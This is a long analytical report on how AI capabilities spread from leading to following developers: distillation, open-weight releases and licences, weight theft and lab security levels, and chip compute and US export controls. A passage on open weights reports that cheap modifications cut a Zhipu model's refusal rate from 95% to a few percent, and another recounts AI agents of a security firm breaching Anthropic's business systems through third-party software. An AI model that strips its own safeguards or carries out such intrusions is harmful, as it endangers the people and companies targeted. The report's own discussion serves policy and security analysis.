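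Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less compute for pretraining when judged by GPQA alone, and at least hundreds of times less when judged by MATH. Across a broad range of skills, the saving is probably several-fold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. If distillation tripled what a follower could do with its compute, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold, which is a large benefit but still leaves a gap to close in other ways. Epoch AI calls its estimate a weak guess, and it depends on a handful of models that developers trained and tested differently.

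People who train models tend to think the effect of distillation is shrinking. Lambert says it matters mostly in fine-tuning, when developers show a model examples of a new skill before reinforcement learning begins. It helps most when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. As reinforcement learning has grown, more of a model's final performance has come from work done after fine-tuning. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Teams that publish their training recipes have struggled to gain anything from switching to the strongest models, and a smaller one sometimes works better.

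Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that Chinese laboratories could do without distilling American models. American developers pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to write out solutions, and Chinese developers could do the same, but distilling is cheaper. DeepSeek also trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to start from, though it was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly. Beren works at Zyphra, which also distils other models, and so has a reason to play down the advantage distillation gives. Kevin Xu, who visited the accused laboratories, similarly concludes in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback for some, mainly independent laboratories that lack a large technology company's data.

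On this evidence, distillation is one of several causes of Chinese models' performance. It saves followers money and time, perhaps a great deal when they are training a particular skill. Showing that it is the main cause would require an estimate of how Chinese models would score without it, and nobody has published one.

### A bought product and a rented one

Analysts often compare distillation with reverse engineering, as Wildeford does in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Both start from a product the leader sells, and neither needs the leader's cooperation. Both leave the copier with work to do. The imitators Mansfield studied spent on average 65% of what the innovator had spent, and a distiller still has to train a large model and run its own reinforcement learning.

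An engineer who takes apart a train or a lithography machine can see its components and work out how they fit together, but a developer distilling a rival's model sees only its outputs. The developer collects thousands of examples of good performance and trains its own model to perform similarly, without anybody having to understand how the rival's model does it. This makes distillation faster than reverse engineering a machine, but it teaches the staff less. Chinese railway engineers learned how to build the foreign trains, if not why the designs worked, while a developer that distills a model may learn neither how to build the original nor why it works.

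Distillers also start later than many of the rivals Mansfield studied, who knew of a product long before its launch and began copying early. A distiller can't start until it has access to the teacher. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. If a long training run takes about three months, a follower has little time to train from scratch after a new teacher comes out. It has to add the teacher's answers late in training, or learn from an older model and make the remaining improvements itself.

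Unlike the seller of a machine, a model's developer keeps some control after the sale. It can refuse to answer customers it suspects or alter the answers they get, as the security agencies recommend. Toner warns that such defences will also affect legitimate customers. A developer can protect itself more fully by limiting its strongest models to its own staff or a few chosen clients. Competitors could then learn only from its weaker models, but the developer would lose the income from selling the strongest ones more widely.

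## How model weights cross borders

Anyone who obtains a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation that distilling a rival's model produces, and needs only chips and a few engineers to run it. Developers often publish weights for anyone to download. Somebody may also copy weights without permission, but such thefts, if they happen, seldom become public.

### Who publishes weights, and why

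Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge far less for their best products than foreign competitors do, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). The commission, which advises Congress, found that Alibaba's Qwen models were the largest family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 and more than any earlier open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

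Developers have fairly clear commercial reasons to publish or withhold weights. A developer with the best model can charge for access, but if it published the weights, any hosting company could sell the same service for less. A developer a few months behind has less to lose by publishing. Foreign companies that wouldn't send customer data to a server in China may still run a Chinese model on their own servers. Outside developers then write tools for the model and find its faults, which makes the next version easier to sell. The publisher can still earn money by hosting the model or by charging for a stronger one. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, describes Chinese companies trying several such strategies and calls their long-term success uncertain.

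In older industries, companies mostly licensed mature technology and kept the newest at home, as RCA did when it sold Taiwan a 7.5-micron process. Moonshot, by contrast, published the weights of its flagship model.

### What the licences allow

A weights file usually comes with a licence, which users do not have to negotiate. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work, and expressly allowed others to distil the model. Other developers attach conditions. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required very large products to display the model's name.

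Some licences try to restrict use by location. In 2025 Meta withheld the rights to its Llama 4 models from companies based in the European Union, although anyone there could obtain the weights.

A developer that has no contact with its users will struggle to enforce such terms. Kawasaki could at least see when its former partner offered trains for export, but a company that builds on someone else's weights can sell the result under its own name, and the original developer may never notice.

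### What a copy is good for

A company with a copy of a model's weights on its own servers can keep using the model for as long as it likes, train it further on its own records and pass the result on. It can also remove the model's safeguards.

Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, published a model in 2026 that normally refused about 95% of harmful requests. Modifications costing an estimated $4,400 cut that rate to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Because an open-weight developer can't correct copies of its model after release, it has to test beforehand what other people could turn the model into. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met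 all of the paper's four criteria for such testing, and most met none.

Someone with a copy of a model's weights still can't build the next model from them alone. The American research organisation RAND (2024) reported that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

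A company can also develop an existing model further, instead of only running it or building one from scratch. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, which let it skip the long first training run and focus on coding. If Moonshot stops publishing its models, Anysphere will have to find another base or train its own.

A copy of a strong model can also speed up a laboratory's own research. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Kimi K3 ranked alongside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run quickly on AI chips. The laboratory can also use the copy to train other models through distillation, drawing on the full output probabilities that a closed service doesn't reveal. A laboratory with researchers and chips therefore gains far more from the weights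 than a company that only wants a chatbot, as Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict.

### No border and no recall

RCA trained a few dozen Taiwanese engineers, and Alstom assigned each of its technologies to a named Chinese factory. By contrast, a weights file posted on a public website becomes available in every country at once, and governments don't need to negotiate with anybody to get it. Whether people in a country can run the largest models still depends on the chips they have.

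The owner also loses powers that sellers kept in the older industries:

| Transfer | Who received it | What the owner could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kawasaki's train design | One Chinese train maker | Invoke a contract that confined its use to China |
| AMD's processor design | Ventures with one Chinese investor | Withhold later generations, as it did from 2019 |
| ASML's lithography machines | Buyers with export approval | Stop servicing them |
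| An open-weight model | Anyone | Withhold later models |

AMD and an open-weight developer both keep control of their next generation of products, which may be very valuable in such a fast-moving field. A government could pressure a developer to stop publishing models, but neither could get the existing copies back. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a company that has downloaded a model can also keep using it if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

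### American companies and Chinese models

In 2026 open weights mostly flow from China to America, although until recently most discussion of technology transfer between the two countries assumed that knowledge flowed the other way. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months studying why American companies adopt Chinese models, and their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the findings on 20 November. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model website over the previous year. In the latest independent ranking that the committees looked at, the best American open-weight model came tenth, with six Chinese models above it.

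The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had used 25 Chinese model families, each with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. Anysphere's use of a Moonshot model became public only after an independent developer identified the model.

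Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them. Measuring this trade in dollars, as economists do with royalties, would therefore miss it. Downloads are a poor measure too, because one download may serve millions of customers while another may never be used.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen fear that companies will come to depend on Chinese models too, and they point to state support that lets the developers sell at a loss. Researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences already require large commercial users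 to negotiate separate agreements.

The companies' answers only partly support the comparison. DoorDash said it might need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. A network operator can't replace its radio towers that fast. But the chairmen are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio tower, since companies can rename a model and build it into other products.

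The committees also worry about what the models might do. They accept that running a Chinese model in the United States greatly reduces the risk that customer data will reach China, but this does not remove flaws in the model. Their report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

The threat from hackers is more serious. NIST, the American government's standards institute, called Zhipu's latest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. An American developer judged it comparable at building complete exploits to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that nobody can assume the United States still has a six-month lead in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put Zhipu's model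 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in October. Either way, attackers can get for free a capability that Anthropic had restricted to selected customers.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, require an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and build an American open-weight alternative.

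That last recommendation amounts to accepting much of the case for openness. The chairmen found that companies chose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that no American developer offered the same combination. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese industry experts who called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the companies' own reasons for choosing the models support the experts' point about costs.

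Companies also get a model that they can inspect and that no supplier can withdraw. American developers such as Thinking Machines have in turn learned from open Chinese models.

The most common safety argument for open release is that it adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency accepted a version of this argument and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though it recommended watching for new risks. The argument was stronger then. It weakens when an open model becomes nearly as capable as a closed one that its developer has deliberately held back, which may now have happened in cybersecurity.

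A ban on American companies using Chinese models would do little to reduce the risk from hackers, who could still download the models. It would also make Airbnb pay more for customer support. To reduce the risk, governments would have to influence which models Chinese laboratories publish, or help defenders fix flaws sooner.

### Leaks by people who had permission

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on an online forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but enthusiasts were running the smaller versions on laptops by mid-March. That July, Meta published the next version openly.

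A model from the French company Mistral, close to GPT-4 in performance, also appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a version of it. RAND considers LLaMA a case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and the Mistral model arguably another.

In both cases the weights seem to have leaked through people outside the developer who had legitimate copies. Developers would probably face the same risk if they gave weights to foreign partners, as Microsoft has considered doing with G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Every organisation that holds a copy has its own staff who could leak the weights, and it may guard them less carefully than the company that paid to develop them.

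### How well laboratories guard their weights

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level to match each one. The report covers 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Roughly what they can spend on one operation |
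|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-level agencies in their ordinary work | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The best such agencies on a top-priority mission | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

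Level 5 offers a weaker assurance, because RAND asks only that the developer could plausibly claim to stop most such operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that these attackers' expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

RAND based its work partly on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply, and RAND's scores for which attackers could succeed are rounded averages of their opinions. Nobody has tested a laboratory's security with a 1,000-person attack. The levels are therefore best read as a shared vocabulary.

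Laboratories don't publish a rating on this scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that urges stronger protection, puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3, which means they should withstand criminals but not a determined state. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also judged the companies unprotected against a state that made them a priority.

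The companies' own documents are consistent with this. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025, its policy did not cover state-backed attackers who specifically targeted the company. By February 2026 it had added some controls similar to those in RAND's level 4. It allowed only approved software on certain systems and limited how fast data could leave its network, though level 4 calls for hardware to enforce such limits. Anthropic's published roadmap still showed a gap between its current security and its goal for the following year.

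OpenAI's safety framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model at its highest risk level, "Critical", even if the company never releases it. The essay criticises the framework for leaving those safeguards vague.

Limits on outgoing data work because frontier models are large. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so a copy is slow to move through a narrow connection and easier to notice. RAND thinks developers can protect weights more easily than a model's design, which is much less information and which many staff need to know.

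The methods behind a model are even harder to protect than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A developer could therefore keep its weights safe and still lose much of its lead if someone overhears its methods or an employee leaves with them.

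### Two incidents in October 2026

On 30 September OpenAI found a recording device hidden in one of its conference rooms. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint doesn't say what he wanted the recordings for. A microphone would have captured know-how discussed in meetings, but not model weights.

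Later that month Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former US government staff, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said the agents never reached its model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

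The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside product, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Cathedral sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, while Anthropic benefits from playing them down. The weights sat behind other defences, so the intrusion is poor evidence that an outsider could take them, but it is better evidence that a company's suppliers can be its weakest point.

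An earlier breach also involved a supplier. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began its limited release of Mythos Preview, unauthorised users reached the model through access the company had given to a contractor. They could use the model, but no one has reported that they obtained a copy. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology.

### Why few reports mean little

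No public report describes a foreign government stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, but such a theft could go unreported. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may never learn of the theft. A developer that does learn of it could lose customers and investors by announcing it.

The public may not learn when a model's weights are stolen. California's 2025 act on frontier AI treats stolen weights as a reportable incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to report weight thefts to the European Commission, not the public. RAND's list of attack methods includes a few advanced ones because several experts said states had used them in operations that never became public.

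An outsider worked out that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's model, and people might recognise a stolen model in the same way if the thief offered it to the public. They couldn't if an intelligence agency ran it on its own network.

How much the lack of reports should reassure anyone depends on how often a theft would come to light. If *h* is the chance, judged beforehand, that a theft has happened, and *d* the chance that any theft would by now be public, then hearing nothing changes the estimate to

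*h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*)

If *h* is 10% and nine thefts in ten become public (*d* = 0.9), the absence of any public report cuts the estimate to about 1%. If three in ten do (*d* = 0.3), the estimate falls to about 7%. Both values of *d* are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. A count of known thefts therefore gives only a lower limit on the total and doesn't establish the rate of theft.

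## Chips and computing power as a limit on followers

The staff of Chinese AI laboratories in 2026 know how to train strong models, but they have far fewer chips than their American rivals. This is nearly the opposite of the problem at Kamaishi, where the Japanese ministry had imported good furnaces but did not know how to run them with local materials. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights is also limited by how many chips they have.

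### What developers use chips for

Developers use compute to run experiments, train the models they release and serve customers. At OpenAI, final training runs seem to take the least compute of the three, though they get most of the public attention.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American laboratories had at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that began shipping in 2022, and a newer chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

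| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total compute had grown about 17-fold in two years. In 2025 the company split it roughly evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models of GPT-4's size at once, so it could try many ideas and drop most of them.

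Published papers, new hires and distillation can greatly reduce the compute a follower needs for experiments and training. But to answer customers' questions, the follower still needs about as many chips per user as the leader, or more if its model is less efficient.

The explorer covers only American developers so far, so the comparable Chinese figure is for the whole country, including every company and every use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. That is slightly more than OpenAI had and about a third of what the five American laboratories had together. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) argues that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier laboratories. If that is also true in China, a laboratory such as Moonshot has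 only a small part of the 2 million.

Estimates of China's share of world compute depend on what they count. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records may catch some smuggled chips that sales figures miss.

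### One copy of Kimi K3, and millions of users

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. To save memory, engineers often store each parameter in 4 bits, or half a byte, when they run a model. The weights then take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's B300, a recent data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so five can hold the model's 1,400 gigabytes of weights. Nvidia's standard server has eight of these chips, which leaves about 0.9 terabytes for the text the model is working on. The older H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the weights need ten chips, which takes two servers. A university or a medium-sized company could therefore keep its own copy of one of the strongest open-weight models in a single rack.

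Serving the public takes far more, because a server can produce only a limited amount of text per second. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the parameters in use from memory. One reading can serve many conversations at once, but each conversation also takes up its own memory.

Suppose that one eight-chip server produces 5,000 tokens a second in total, or 432 million a day. Ten million people who each use 20,000 tokens a day need 200 billion. That takes about 460 servers if demand is perfectly even. If demand in the busiest hour is twice the average, it takes about 930 servers, or some 7,400 chips. A programming agent can use 2 million tokens a day, so one server could support only about 216 of them. These inputs are invented for illustration, and real speeds vary a great deal with the model and the server's setup.

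OpenAI served around a billion people with roughly half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 users.

The number of chips also determines how much work a country can get out of a model it already has. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than the American models, so it uses more tokens on the same problem. A laboratory could match a rival's test scores and still complete only a fraction of the rival's work each day. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold, so capacity is becoming scarcer for everyone.

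### Why cheaper training does not remove the leader's advantage

The cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls quickly. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that recognised 93% of the pictures in a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that falling costs help both followers and leaders.

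They write the performance *p* that a developer gets for an investment of *i* dollars as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer that keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.

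According to figures cited by Pilz and colleagues, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together they make a given result about 3.6 times cheaper each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $28 million in one year, $8 million in two and about $2 million in three. A developer with an $8 million budget can therefore reach today's frontier in two years. By then, a developer still spending $100 million gets nearly 13 times as much effective compute as it does today, and it has probably found abilities that no smaller developer can reproduce yet.

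The argument is a conceptual model, and Pilz and colleagues do not claim to know the shape of the real curves. They also describe conditions under which followers catch up. One is a task with a performance ceiling, where the leader eventually runs out of room to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget would barely improve them. Another is a leader publishing its model's weights, which lets everyone else use the model without paying to train it.

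Other conditions favour the leader. Large developers have raised their spending much faster than small ones, design some of their own chips, and keep more of their methods secret.

The largest spenders also usually develop dangerous abilities first, and others acquire them later. Pilz and colleagues think this gives the leader a chance to build defences in the meantime, for example by using its better model to find and fix software flaws. They are less hopeful about biology, where a strong model may not find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design.

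### The same lag and a larger gap

A simple formula connects the compute gap with the time lag. If a follower has 1/*r* of the leader's effective compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor *G* each year, then the leader was where the follower is now

ln *r* / ln *G* years ago.

OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. If its algorithms also improved 2.5-fold a year, its effective compute grew about tenfold a year (*G* ≈ 10). At that rate, a follower with a tenth of OpenAI's effective compute is a year behind, and one with a third is about six months behind. The lag stays the same as long as the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's.

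Under this formula, a lag can shrink because the whole field has sped up, even when the follower's compute disadvantage is unchanged. If neither side raised its spending and *G* were only 3.6, the same tenfold disadvantage would mean a lag of 1.8 years.

A steady lag can also hide a growing difference in what the models can do. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every four months. (The length is the time a human would need, and a model "can complete" a task if it succeeds half the time.) Suppose that the leader's model can do eight-hour tasks today and that the follower is always four months behind:

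| | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| In one year | 64 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| In two years | 512 hours | 256 hours | 256 hours |

The difference in task length grows from half a working day to more than six working weeks, although the lag stays at four months and the follower's tasks are always half as long as the leader's. Which measure matters depends on the use. For an ability with a threshold, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, only the four-month lag matters. For a company choosing which model to give a month-long project, the difference in hours matters more. If progress sped up to a doubling every two months, the same lag would leave the follower with tasks a quarter as long as the leader's.

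### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the compute gap wide by requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has rewritten the rules repeatedly. In late 2023 it changed the performance limits and required a licence for sales to companies based in restricted countries, wherever they operate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed next to the processor. The aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Restricting memory is effective because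 memory determines how many chips a model like Kimi K3 needs.

US export policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to help domestic chip makers, according to the Washington think tank IFP. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the much more powerful H200.

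The rule that carried this out, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. BIS used to presume that it would refuse such licences, but now it decides case by case. The seller must show that the exports will not delay orders from American customers, and it may send China no more than half as many chips of a given type as it ships to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must test each shipment. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so under the rules as written, a Chinese firm could get an H200 more easily in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

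Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports of H200 chips to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). If The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* is right, exports were this low even though Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

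The largest change of 2026 was a limit on renting chips. Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them by the hour from a data centre abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips bound for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

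Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing power. An H200 counts for just under 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Those chips could hold dozens of copies of Kimi K3 and serve a good number of customers, but are far too few to train a frontier model. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

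### Smuggled and rented chips

*Diversion and resale* estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. The low end rests on indictments and press investigations, which account for nearly 300,000. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

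Trade statistics give some evidence that AI chips reach China through other countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports a similar mismatch with Taiwan, with China recording 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the mismatch mainly shows that the servers passed through other countries. Many could be ordinary, unrestricted servers, but Nanos and colleagues think a large share contained AI chips because the average price of those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000.

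SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. This is near the top of Epoch AI's range, though SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of an additional year. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers, and outsiders cannot check all of it.

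Nobody has a good figure for how much US compute Chinese developers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies do not publish the number. Because of this renting, Chinese developers have more compute than any count of chips inside China shows. Nanos and colleagues say that it is not illegal for a Chinese company to build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

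The November rule had quick effects. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business by early December and expected that Chinese laboratories might train at home and serve customers from abroad. That division would make sense because a training run needs thousands of chips in one place, while a developer can serve customers from many small sites.

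### What China makes itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which is four years older. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. Without foreign supplies of it, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Chinese fabs also lack the best lithography machines. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

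Software is a further problem. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a mature set of tools, whereas the Chinese equivalents are unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. DeepSeek's experience fits this. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that trying to use Huawei chips delayed the training of the company's next model, and that the company still served most of its tokens on Western hardware.

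### How much the controls slowed Chinese developers

Any estimate of how much the controls delay China depends on a guess about how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without them. The lag formula converts that guess into months. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, twice as many chips would put China about 3.6 months further ahead, and three times as many would put it nearly six months further ahead. By the same formula, smuggling, which raised China's compute by about half, shortened the lag by around two months.

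These figures are probably too high for test scores, because the formula ignores what followers learn from published work, distillation and hired staff. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, which under the formula would imply only a twofold compute gap. The real gap is several times larger, so knowledge has evidently made up much of the difference. Knowledge cannot make up for missing compute in the same way when companies serve their models, so the controls have probably limited how many customers and agents Chinese companies can support more than they have delayed those companies in reaching a given level of capability.

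Critics of the controls argue, with some justification, that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies learned to process very large batches of requests together and to split the reading of a prompt and the writing of an answer between different machines. But DeepSeek and others published many of their methods, and a laboratory with ten times the chips can use the same savings. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. Such efficiency gains therefore narrow the gap only while they stay secret or if the leaders fail to adopt them.

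The other argument is that the controls gave Huawei a protected market, so some American policymakers would sell China better Nvidia chips to take customers away from Huawei. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The controls must have helped, but Beijing wanted a domestic industry anyway, as its ban on the H20 showed. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up. Epoch AI's point about memory supports McGuire. If a shortage of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, Huawei will probably sell all of them whether or not Nvidia is in the market, and each H200 that reaches China adds to the country's compute.

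## How far followers are behind now

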